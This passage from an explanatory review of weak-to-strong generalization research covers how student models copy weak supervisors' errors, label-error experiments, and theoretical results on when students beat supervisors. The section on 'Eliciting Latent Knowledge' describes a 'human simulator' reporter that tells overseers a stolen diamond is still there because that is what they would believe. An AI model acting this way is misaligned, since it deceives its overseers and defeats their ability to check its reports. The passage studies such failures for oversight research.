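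The supervisors were wrong on 20.8% of the questions, and the ceiling models repeated about 52% of those mistakes (10.8 / 20.8). The ceiling models also agreed with the supervisors on about 87% of all questions, well above the supervisors' accuracy of 79.2%. Burns and colleagues took agreement above the supervisor's accuracy as a sign of imitation, but these models never saw the supervisors' labels. However, Goel and colleagues trained the ceiling models on the same half of the data as the supervisors, which may have made their mistakes more alike.

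Goel and colleagues also reported how often the students were right, depending on whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. The shares of questions below follow from their average accuracies:

| Supervisor | Ceiling model | Share of test questions | Student correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | 12% |

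When the two rows in which the supervisor was wrong are combined, the students repeated about 59% of its mistakes, compared with 52% for the ceiling models. The students would therefore probably have made most of these mistakes without the weak labels. The estimate is rough because averages taken over different datasets don't combine exactly. The table implies a student accuracy of 83.9%, while the reported average was 82.5%, so the 59% could be off by several points. The students were also trained with the confidence loss, and naive students would probably have repeated more of the supervisor's mistakes.

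The students' answers to their training questions give clearer evidence that wrong labels have an effect. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, students gave the wrong answer on 44% of the questions they had trained on, compared with 28% of test questions. Neither the supervisor nor the ceiling model had trained on either set, so the two sets should be about equally hard.

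That 16-point difference shows students fitting individual wrong labels. It is harder to say how much of the remaining 28% comes from learning the supervisor's general patterns of error. Some of these errors would probably have appeared anyway, since Goel and colleagues found that about 11% of predictions changed when they trained a model on the other half of the data with correct labels.

Following the supervisor can also help. On questions the ceiling model got wrong, students were right 42% of the time when the supervisor was right and 12% of the time when the supervisor was also wrong. Goel and colleagues took this as evidence that students learn things from the supervisor that the large model would otherwise miss. But part of the difference may exist because the questions the supervisor gets right tend to be easier.

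They also found that students improved more on tasks where their answers differed more from the supervisor's before weak-to-strong training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they accounted for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The remaining link makes sense because a student can't easily correct a mistake it would have made by itself.

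### Why the size trend needs the same baseline

A larger model trained on correct labels will usually solve more of the questions that a small supervisor gets wrong. The ceiling model's share of repeated mistakes should therefore fall with size too. Without that baseline, a fall in the student's share doesn't show that weak labels have less influence on larger students. Consider two hypothetical pairs with the same supervisor:

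| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mistakes repeated by the student | 75% | 60% |
| Supervisor's mistakes repeated by the ceiling model | 70% | 40% |
| Difference due to weak labels | 5 points | 20 points |

The larger student repeats fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, but the weak labels have harmed it more. The 2023 finding fits both this pattern and a real decline in imitation. Goel and colleagues can't tell us which is correct, because their students were all of similar size.

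Two studies, by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. This is compatible with the 2023 trend because those studies compared models that were both becoming more capable. Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed while the student grew, so the gap in ability between the two models widened.

PGR provides some indirect evidence of how imitation changes with student size. On a yes-or-no task, a student falls short of its ceiling because it repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes than the ceiling model does, misses more of the questions the supervisor got right, or both. On language tasks, PGR rose with student size, so this shortfall shrank relative to the gap between supervisor and ceiling. On reward modeling, the shortfall was about nine-tenths of the gap at nearly every size. Larger language students may therefore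 have been relatively less affected by imitation, but there is little sign of this for reward models.

A direct test would compare the student's mistakes with the ceiling model's at each size. This would require no extra training, because any experiment that reports PGR already includes a ceiling model.

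## Why some supervisor mistakes are copied and others are not

A student can learn a mistake from its supervisor only if something about the question predicts the mistake. If a supervisor always misjudges sarcastic reviews, a student that can detect sarcasm can learn to misjudge them too. If the same number of labels were wrong at random, there would be no pattern to learn. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters by designing label errors and training students on the resulting labels.

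### Copyable errors and random errors

The simplest test used SciQ, a set of simple science questions, and a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 series. For each question, Burns and colleagues recorded the model's internal state as a list of *d* numbers, called features. They then trained linear probes on these features without changing the model itself. A linear probe multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results:

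*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w_k x_k*

It answers "yes" if *s* is positive and "no" otherwise. The supervisor used only the first *k* features, and the student used a larger set that included them. The student can therefore copy the supervisor exactly by giving the shared features the same weights and the extra features a weight of zero.

The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and then gave hard labels to another 13,000. Students trained on those labels were not much more accurate than their supervisors, although their extra features could have made them so. On test questions, the students agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because of the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

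The extra features helped so little because the probe was trained to match the supervisor's labels. A probe that copies the supervisor matches all 13,000 of them, so using the extra features to correct a mistake would increase the training loss. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical example of the same effect, where supervisors have the same average error but the student ends up with twice as much error when it can represent their largest mistakes.

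For comparison, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on this set became substantially more accurate than its labels.

Suppose that 30% of the labels are flipped. Of the questions whose correct answer is "yes", 70% are still labeled "yes". Because nothing distinguishes these from the other 30%, the student minimizes its loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7 on all of them. That is above 0.5, so it answers "yes" every time, which is correct. With enough data, a student can therefore correctly answer every question that its features allow it to, even though 30% of its labels are wrong.

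More data therefore helps a student average random flips away, whereas with a real supervisor it pushes the student toward perfect imitation.

Burns and colleagues also combined the two kinds of error. They took a supervisor that used 300 features, randomly flipped some of its labels, and trained a student that used all the features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. Averaging removed the random errors but left the supervisor's own errors.

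Given this result, it is important to say whether a student has improved on its supervisor or only on the noisy labels. Suppose the supervisor is 80% accurate and a fifth of its labels are then flipped, which leaves them 68% accurate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the student reaches 80% and the ceiling is 90%, its PGR is 0.55 measured against the noisy labels but zero measured against the supervisor. The result may also explain why adding noise to the weak labels in the ordinary experiments didn't make students more accurate.

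These probe results come from one dataset and one model's features. But Burns and colleagues found that probes followed much the same trends as finetuned models in the ordinary weak-to-strong setup, which makes it more likely that the lesson applies to finetuned models too.

### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues then compared six sets of labels on several of the language datasets. One set came from a real weak supervisor, and they made the other five by flipping correct labels until each set matched the supervisor's error rate. The last column below is an inference from how they chose the labels to flip.

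| Label set | Where the wrong labels are | What a student needs in order to copy them |
|---|---|---|
| Real supervisor | Questions the small model gets wrong | A sense of the small model's weaknesses |
| Random | Anywhere | Nothing would help |
| Longest inputs | The longest texts | The length of the text and the correct answer |
| Shortest inputs | The shortest texts | The length of the text and the correct answer |
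| Ceiling model unsure | Questions on which the ceiling model is least confident | The correct answer to questions the large model finds hard |
| Ceiling model confidently right | Questions the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence | The correct answer and a sense of how obvious it is |

All six sets have the same label accuracy and ceiling, so any difference in PGR comes from the students' accuracy. Burns and colleagues reported that generalization could "vary wildly" with the structure of the errors. They singled out random flips as an easy way to get good generalization.

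During training, students learned easy-to-fit errors, such as those on the longest inputs, much faster than they learned the real supervisor's errors, as measured by their agreement with the labels. When the errors were random label flips, students often kept generalizing better throughout training instead of starting to imitate the errors.

The sets based on the ceiling model's confidence are harder to interpret. To reproduce a flipped label, a student has to work out the correct answer and then give the opposite one. It can't do this reliably on questions that leave the large model unsure, so these errors should be hard to copy. Copying them would also do little harm, because the ceiling model probably gets many of these questions wrong anyway. When the ceiling model is confidently right, the opposite answer is just as obvious as the correct one. A student could learn to reverse its answer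 whenever it is very sure, and each mistake it copied this way would be on a question that the ceiling model gets right. Burns and colleagues said they wanted to include a "hard-to-model" bias and an "adversarial" one, which seem to correspond to these two sets.

A real supervisor is unlikely to fail on exactly the longest texts, but real data can contain similar patterns. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors and unlabeled data with systematic biases, such as a link between the answer and a demographic group irrelevant to the task. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where its confidence is highest, using generalized cross-entropy, a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

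Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss, generalized cross-entropy, directly on the weak labels and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. The probe experiments suggest a reason. The loss gives less weight to labels that the student considers unlikely. This works well against random errors, which a student can't predict, but not against a wrong label that the student has already learned to expect.

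### When the prompt contains the supervisor's answer

Burns and colleagues also tested a case where the supervisor's labels were very easy to copy. They ended every prompt with "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same words with "incorrect", depending on the weak label. A student could then match its supervisor by reading a single word, in both training and testing.

| | Original tasks | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
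|---|---|---|
| Average PGR, naive finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Average PGR, auxiliary confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Naive students recovered almost none of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. If that gap is 25 points, a PGR of 0.2 means a gain of five points of accuracy, and a PGR of 0.002 a gain of 0.05 points. With the confidence loss, some tasks still showed a real gain, but the average gain is small compared with its margin of error.

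The added sentence left the students' knowledge intact, because neither the questions nor the large models' pretraining had changed. A student can therefore know the correct answer and still imitate its supervisor when the supervisor's answer is easier to produce.

### Human supervisors and the human simulator

A model that is very good at predicting people might be in a similar position when it trains on human labels. It could work out what the human would say instead of reading the human's answer in the prompt. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls such a model a "human simulator".

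"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Developers then train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening in the vault, using answers from people who have watched the video.

Now suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and the video looks normal. The prediction model's internal state may well include the swap, because the model had to work out the events in the vault to predict the video. There are two ways the reporter could answer when someone asks whether the diamond is still there:

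- A direct translator puts what the prediction model has worked out into words, and answers no.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and answers yes.

If people label only scenes that they understand completely, the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers in training and have the same loss, so it is unclear which one training would produce. If the people make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside. They thought there were plausible ways to remove them from the training data, and that it would be hard to get a direct translator even without them.

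In weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor's mistakes are in the training labels from the start, so the loss always favors a student that simulates its supervisor. The student models in the 2023 experiments had little training in simulating small models, but future models will have had a great deal of training in simulating people.

This is a reason to doubt that the 2023 size trend would hold for human supervisors. A larger student would probably know more about the task, which would make it copy fewer mistakes, but it would probably also be better at predicting its supervisor, which would make it copy more. The 2023 experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. Burns and colleagues conjectured that if two models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will generalize worse under naive finetuning.

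The reward-modeling experiment can't settle this either, even though its data came from people. Its "correct" labels were the replies that people preferred, so a student that perfectly predicted human preferences would have scored 100%, even on comparisons where people chose badly. To detect a human simulator, experimenters need questions that the human supervisors get wrong but someone else can answer correctly.

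However, human supervision would probably produce a PGR between the near-zero value in the prompt experiment and the value with random errors. The prompt experiment gave the student its supervisor's answer, even on the test questions. A student of human supervisors would have to infer that answer from the question, which is harder, and it would sometimes be wrong. Some human errors are also slips, which the student would average out like random flips.

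The argument about the diamond also has a limited purpose. Christiano and colleagues wanted training methods that work even in the worst case, so they counted any plausible failure against a method, however unlikely. Their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but they didn't estimate how often it would.

Human supervision could still move toward the bad end of the range over time, because as a model gets better at predicting people, it matters less whether the prompt contains the human's answer. Christiano and colleagues recommended collecting data from different people who might make different mistakes. The experiment that combined random flips with a copyable supervisor suggests this could help, since mistakes that vary from person to person would partly average out. It also suggests that mistakes nearly everyone makes, such as taking a convincing fake diamond for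 a real one, would remain.

A more direct test would use human supervisors who know less than the model. Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders label data for the strongest available models. Adults could then check whether the models had learned the right answers or the children's mistakes.

### Gains when supervisor and student make different mistakes

In the experiments with artificial labels, only the errors varied, but most of those labels look nothing like a real supervisor's. Goel and colleagues compared real supervisors, measuring how similar each one's answers were to the student's before any weak-to-strong training.

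Simple agreement would be misleading, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. If two models have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they should agree on this share of the questions:

expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

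CAPA compares the actual agreement with this figure:

CAPA = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers, so two models at 49% and 51% count as nearly alike even though their final answers differ.

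Suppose a supervisor is right on 80% of the questions and an untrained student on 75%, so their expected agreement is 65%. Two such students could have very different relationships to the supervisor:

| | Similar student | Different student |
|---|---|---|
| Actual agreement | 86% | 72% |
| CAPA | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Only the student is right | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Only the supervisor is right | 9.5% | 16.5% |
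| Both are wrong | 15.5% | 8.5% |

The different student can already correctly answer more than half of the questions its supervisor gets wrong, while the similar student can answer less than a quarter. The different student also has more to learn from its supervisor's correct answers, so it could gain more from training if it learns those answers without losing the ability to answer the questions it already gets right.

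That would help explain why Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor. The link was much weaker after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. The adjustment is important because they measured gain from the student's own starting point, and a student that starts far behind has more room to gain, whatever kinds of mistakes it makes. Students began at 75.1% on average and gained 7.4 points, but the first 4.1 points only brought them level with their supervisors. Similarity has a modest effect of its own, with an adjusted correlation of −0.35, and accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

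Their results also suggest that the usual strong ceiling is too low. On about 3% of the questions, the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, so the supervisor could have added about three points to the ceiling model's score. Copying a supervisor less is therefore not always better, because a student that simply ignored its supervisor would give up those points.

Goel and colleagues cautioned that they had found only a correlation. Testing for a cause would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable, which they considered an open problem. The six label sets avoid this problem by varying the labels while keeping the student the same. They provide the stronger evidence that the structure of errors affects what a student learns, though the comparison of real models suggests that the effect is smaller when the errors occur naturally.

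## When theory says a student can beat its supervisor

In simple mathematical models, it is possible to calculate exactly how much of a supervisor's error a student picks up. Most of these models replace yes-or-no answers with numbers. The task is a function *f* that gives the correct number for each input, such as the quality of a reply. The supervisor predicts *f* + *e*, where *e* is its error. The student can produce only the functions in some set *S*, and training picks the one closest to the supervisor's predictions. The distance between two functions is the average squared difference between their outputs:

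‖*g* − *h*‖² = average over inputs of (*g*(*x*) − *h*(*x*))²

### Gain and misfit

Suppose *S* contains every weighted sum of a fixed list of features, as it does for a linear probe. Any function then splits into a part inside *S*, which the student can reproduce, and a part outside *S*, which it can't. The two parts are perpendicular, meaning that their average product is zero, so Pythagoras's theorem applies to the supervisor's error:

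‖*e*‖² = ‖*e*_in‖² + ‖*e*_out‖²

If *f* lies in *S*, the student predicts *f* + *e*_in, which is all of *f* plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. The student's own error is ‖*e*_in‖², and its gain over the supervisor is ‖*e*_out‖². The labels differ from the student's predictions by (*f* + *e*) − (*f* + *e*_in) = *e*_out, so the gain equals the squared distance between the student's predictions and the labels.

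Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) called this distance the misfit in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They proved that the gain is at least as large as the misfit whenever *f* lies in *S* and *S* is convex, meaning that *S* contains every weighted average of any two of its members.

Three supervisors with the same total error of 5 can therefore be worth very different amounts to a student:

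| Error inside *S* | Error outside *S* | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the last row, the student can represent everything its supervisor gets wrong, so it copies all of it.

If part of *f* lies outside *S*, the student can't learn that part even from correct labels, which leaves an error *A*. The student's total error is then *A* + ‖*e*_in‖², and its gain is ‖*e*_out‖² − *A*. With *A* = 2, the students in the first two rows have errors of 3 and 6, so the second is now worse than its supervisor. These values match those in Li and Cai's example of equally accurate supervisors.

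Charikar and colleagues tested the misfit result on artificial data, molecular data and language datasets, and found that gain and misfit matched closely. They also proved a version that allows for limited data and a target slightly outside *S*, with extra error terms in the bound. One of these terms shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

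The convexity condition holds when training adjusts only a model's last layer. Burns and colleagues finetuned whole models in their main experiments, and the functions a whole network can produce generally don't form a convex set. They also used cross-entropy instead of squared loss on the language tasks. Zeinalpour and Najafi report that Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the misfit result to a wider family of losses. Even with that extension, full finetuning generally doesn't meet the convexity condition.

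### Why added capacity doesn't explain the size trend

Suppose a larger student can represent everything a smaller one can, and more. If the smaller student could already represent *f*, the extra capacity can only bring more of the supervisor's error inside *S*, so the larger student's error will be the same or higher.

With errors in place of accuracies, PGR is the fall in error from supervisor to student, divided by the fall from supervisor to ceiling model. If *f* lies in *S*, the ceiling model's error is zero and PGR is ‖*e*_out‖² / ‖*e*‖². The three students in the table have PGRs of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so PGR would also fall as capacity grows. Burns and colleagues instead saw it rise on language tasks. The linear probes that could represent their supervisors' errors barely outperformed those supervisors, so they resemble the student in the last row.

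Extra capacity can help if the smaller student couldn't represent the whole task. Whether PGR rises then depends on what the additional functions capture:

| | *A* | Error inside *S* | Student's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller student | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Larger student that adds mostly task | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Larger student that adds as much error as task | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |

Both larger students can represent the whole task, but only one of them recovers a larger share of the gap.

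*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies how quickly errors shrink as data and models grow. Its supervisor and student both fit weighted sums of randomly generated features, with a penalty on large weights. The student's error can shrink faster than its supervisor's only if the supervisor is effectively the "richer" model. Richness depends on the amount of data and the penalty as well as the number of features, so a student with more features can still be effectively simpler.

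If larger student language models recover more of the gap, something must make them learn the intended task more readily than the supervisor's errors. Theorists have studied several possible causes.

### Features that fit the task better

A better model doesn't necessarily have a larger *S*. In some of Charikar and colleagues' artificial experiments, the supervisor and the student each fitted a weighted sum of its own 16 features, and the student's features were closer to the ones that generated the correct answers. The student's *S* was no bigger than the supervisor's, but it contained a closer match to those answers, and much of the supervisor's error fell outside it.

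Charikar and colleagues compared this to language learning. Someone who already speaks Spanish and French can learn Italian from a mediocre teacher more easily than someone who speaks only English. They also found that a less expressive network learned better features when little data was available for learning them, and so should count as the "strong" model. On this account, a student's size matters only to the extent that it comes with better features.

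Good features may make up for very poor labels. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* analyzes a classification problem in which the weak labels are hardly better than random guesses and the student's features suit the task better than the supervisor's. Depending on the setting, the student either generalizes successfully or guesses at random.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion without changing which functions the student can represent. They used ridge regression, which adds a penalty to the loss for large weights:

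loss = average squared difference from the labels + λ × (sum of squared weights)

Ordinary ridge regression penalizes every weight equally. The student used a weighted version that penalizes some directions less than others. If the less penalized directions are the ones that matter for the task, the student can beat its supervisor even when the supervisor's own penalty is the best possible.

Moniri and Hassani suggested that better pretraining could give a model this kind of advantage. That would explain the size trend if larger models' features were better matched to the 22 language tasks. But the theorem assumes the match rather than deriving it from pretraining.

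### Stronger regularization

A student can also gain by correcting a supervisor that fitted its training data too closely. Moniri and Hassani studied this case using ordinary ridge regression on the same features for both models. The supervisor trains on correct answers with noise added, and the student trains on the supervisor's predictions for new inputs.

The best penalty for the supervisor is σ²*d*/*n*, where σ² is the variance of the noise, *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of training examples. If the supervisor's penalty is at least this large, the student can never beat the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is smaller, a student with more examples than features can always beat the supervisor with a suitable penalty of its own. A student with fewer examples than features can do so only if an additional condition holds and its own penalty is neither too small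 nor too large.

As an example, take 500 features, 1,000 noisy examples and a noise variance of 0.25, with the correct weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The best penalty is 0.125. A supervisor that uses no penalty has an error of 0.25, not counting the noise itself. Now give the student unlimited labels. Its penalty λ then simply multiplies each of the supervisor's weights by 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.25, every weight shrinks by a fifth. This loses some of the correct signal but removes more of the error:

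student's error = (1 − 0.8)² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20

The student beats its supervisor, although a supervisor with the best penalty would have had an even lower error, about 0.175. If λ is above about 0.67, the student shrinks the weights so much that it does worse than its supervisor.

The student in this example has no more features than the supervisor and no better knowledge of the task, so the mechanism gives no reason to expect PGR to rise with student size. The mechanism also depends on the supervisor being poorly tuned. In the 2023 study, stronger weight decay and dropout did not significantly improve results, which is some evidence that a lack of explicit regularization wasn't the main problem there.

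### Early stopping

Early stopping can filter out errors that a student is perfectly able to represent. When a linear model trains by gradient descent from zero, it learns some directions faster than others. After training time *t*, it has learned this fraction of whatever the labels contain in a given direction:

1 − e^(−*st*)

Here *s* is the direction's strength, which increases with the features' variation along it. Suppose the task lies in a direction with a strength of 1, and the supervisor's entire error of 5 lies in a direction with a strength of 0.01. At *t* = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the task but 4.9% of the error. Because the error measure is squared, the copied error contributes 5 × 0.049², or about 0.012. At *t* = 1,000, the student has learned nearly all of both, and its error is about 5.

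Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied two-layer networks in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the second is trained. A stronger network in this setting is a wider one, with more random features. They proved that a much wider student can beat even an optimally trained supervisor if its training stops early. If training continued to convergence, the student copied the supervisor's mistakes.

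They also found that the student's error can't be smaller than roughly the square of the supervisor's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) showed that some students reach this limit. The result relies on a simplifying assumption about the random features and concerns a target made of a single type of wave pattern on a sphere. With a mixture of patterns, the gain may be smaller or disappear.

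If we ignore constants, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could train a student with an error of 0.01, and one with an error of 0.01 could train a student with an error of 0.0001. If the ceiling model's error is close to zero, the PGRs would be about 0.9 and 0.99. This increase resembles the finding that better supervisors gave higher PGRs on language tasks, but it doesn't explain the trend with student size.

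Early stopping could help explain that trend if pretraining lets larger models learn the intended task faster while they remain slow to learn the supervisor's errors. The random-feature networks have no pretraining, so the theorems don't test this. The theorems do match another part of the 2023 results, where students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse.

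### Students no stronger than their supervisors

In the ridge example, the student's only advantage was a better penalty. It has no such advantage in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear regression model, where the supervisor and student use the same features and the same training rule, with no penalty or early stopping. In this model, whether the student beats its supervisor depends on the number of weak labels.

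With *m* labels and more than *m* features, many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and training selects the set with the smallest weights. That solution always lies in an *m*-dimensional space determined by the student's training inputs, so the student cannot copy the supervisor exactly. The student outperforms the supervisor if this space preserves more of the correct signal than of the supervisor's noise.

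The best number of labels depends on the noise and on how quickly the variance falls from one feature to the next. Depending on these, the student beats its supervisor when the number of labels, *m*, is within a single range, within either of two separate ranges, or anywhere below the number of features.

Zeinalpour and Najafi then gave the student more random features than the supervisor. In this case, either the number of labels or the student's width can limit how much error it copies, and the scarcer of the two decides:

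- If labels are scarcer, the student wins only when their number falls within a bounded range.
- If features are scarcer, the student wins only when its width is above a threshold, and extra labels then help.

Width matters in the second case, but the result still doesn't predict that students keep improving with size. Once features are no longer the scarcer resource, adding more only reduces estimation noise.

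Two other results concern the training process. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyzed linear regression trained one example at a time by stochastic gradient descent, which leaves random noise in the supervisor's weights. They found that even a student identical to the supervisor can filter out some of this noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a related result by Geng and colleagues (2026) for logistic regression, the yes-or-no counterpart of linear regression, when training stops after a finite time. That setting is closer to the language tasks, which are also yes-or-no problems.

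A student can therefore beat its supervisor without knowing anything about the task that the supervisor doesn't. To measure how much of a gain comes from this kind of filtering, experimenters could train a second student of the supervisor's size on the same weak labels. They would need to compare accuracies instead of PGR, because the ceiling for a student of that size is about the same as the supervisor's score.

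### Students that learn new features

All of these regression models keep their features fixed, and training changes only the features' weights. Moniri and Hassani, like Wu and colleagues, defended this simplification by arguing that finetuning often changes a large pretrained model's features very little. But Burns and colleagues got better results from finetuning whole models than from training a linear probe, so models with fixed features probably leave out part of the effect.

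Moniri and Hassani therefore also studied a nonlinear model in which the task has an easy-to-learn component of its own and a hard-to-learn component that it shares with many other tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy component. The student already knows the hard one from pretraining, learns the easy one from the supervisor's labels, and keeps both. This is close to what Burns and colleagues hoped would happen with GPT-4. However, the proof assumes that the student starts out knowing the hard component, and it covers only a single step of training.

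*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to many training steps, using a two-layer network as a simplified reward model. The reward is a sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in the input. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search for each direction to a space of *s* dimensions out of *d*. The supervisor specializes in one of the tasks.

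This head start greatly reduces the data the student needs. Suppose *d* is 10,000, *s* is 100, and the task has a difficulty exponent of 4. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 1,000 examples for the student, compared with about 10 billion for a supervisor that learns the same direction from noisy correct labels. The student can also keep what it has learned about the other tasks, whereas ordinary finetuning on the target task could make it forget those whose directions are similar to the target's.

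Under the theorem, the student's advantage is that it learns quickly and keeps its other abilities. It isn't guaranteed to beat the supervisor at the supervisor's own task, because the supervisor's errors limit how accurately the student is guaranteed to find the direction. Those errors must also be small to begin with, not much above 0.1 when *s* = 100. The training method differs from the one in the 2023 study. The student generates its own inputs, mostly relevant to the target task, and trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's scores.

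*From Linear to Nonlinear* shows how a student can correct its supervisor's mistakes without any pretraining. The inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only easy signals, so it does no better than chance on inputs with only hard ones. The student is a nonlinear network that can use both.

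A student can beat its supervisor by learning from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals. Suppose that of 1,000 pictures, 600 have only easy signals, 300 have both and 100 have only hard signals. A supervisor that learns the easy signals well labels the first 900 correctly but guesses on the last 100 and gets about half right. Hard signals therefore appear with a correct label about 350 times and with a wrong label about 50 times. A student can learn from these examples which labels the hard signals predict, and correct the supervisor's errors on the last 100 pictures.

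The proof requires inputs with both easy and hard signals to be common enough relative to inputs with only hard ones. Real data might meet this condition. For example, if many sarcastic reviews also include a refund request, a supervisor that detects only the request can still teach a student to recognize sarcasm. But nobody has shown that the errors of the small GPT-4-family models had this structure.

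### When fitting the weak labels reproduces their errors

The theories so far concern when naive finetuning works, but *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) describes conditions under which it falls short. In the paper's setup, the strong student starts as a mixture of concepts, such as different styles of answering. The supervisor demonstrates the right concept but makes systematic errors. Finetuning fits the student to the weak labels while keeping it close to its starting point.

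Let *a* be the squared error due to the supervisor's bias, *b* the corresponding error of the strong model before finetuning, and η the strength with which training holds the student in place. Their result implies that

student's error ≥ (*a* + η²*b*) / (1 + η)²

When η = 0, the case in which *S* contains all of *e*, the error is at least *a*, so the student inherits all of its supervisor's bias. A larger η reduces the error the student takes from its supervisor but increases the error it adds itself. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the best choice is η = 1, which gives a bound of 0.5. Neither a different η nor more data can bring the bound to zero.

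A bound of 0.5 still allows the student to beat a supervisor whose error is 1, so the result is consistent with the finding that naive students often improve on their supervisors. But it rules out full recovery in this model.

Somerstep and colleagues proposed improving the labels before finetuning. They put several weakly labeled examples into the strong model's prompt, add a new question, and have the model answer it. The examples indicate the intended concept, and the model uses its own knowledge to answer. They then finetune on these answers.

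The goal of one experiment was to get GPT-3.5 to answer like a pirate. Its supervisor, the smaller model Falcon-7B, used the right style but named the wrong actor when asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5's refined answer kept the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman. By contrast, when GPT-3.5 was finetuned directly on Falcon's answers and asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it replied in pirate style that it would help but gave no rhymes.

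The proof that refinement works assumes that the strong model already has a concept of the correct behavior, and that weakly labeled examples in a prompt point to that concept. If several examples contained the same mistake, a strong model might treat the mistake as part of what the user wanted.

### Why a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine its value

If *f* lies in *S*, the misfit shows how much the student has gained, and measuring it requires no correct answers. That would be useful for supervising a superhuman model. But nobody can tell from unlabeled data whether *f* lies in *S*, and Li and Cai showed that the same observations can fit opposite conclusions.

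In their example, each input consists of three independent coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. Now consider two possible versions of the correct answer:

| | *f* = *u*/2 + *v* | *f* = −(*u*/2 + *v*) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
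| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |

Both cases have the same inputs, supervisor predictions and student predictions, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them. But the student is worse than its supervisor in one case and much better in the other. The misfit doesn't match the gain in either case.

Choosing among supervisors has the same problem. Li and Cai added a second supervisor that predicts −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The best mixture of labels gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other. Even someone who knew each supervisor's accuracy could choose badly, because the student may filter out most of one supervisor's errors and copy most of another's. In an artificial set of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. Li and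 Cai didn't test how often real supervisors behave this way, and their theory covers only squared loss and students that are linear in their labels.

The example lacks only one number, the average product of *f* and *v*, which is +1 in one case and −1 in the other. A modest number of correctly labeled examples would be enough to estimate it. In general, detecting a gain or loss half as large takes about four times as many labels. The examples also have to include the kinds of input on which the task and the student differ. Li and Cai showed that randomly chosen examples can miss rare kinds of input altogether. With human supervisors, the problem would be worse for questions that nobody can answer reliably, because no correct labels would exist for them.

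## What the student already knew, and why chess and reward modeling lagged

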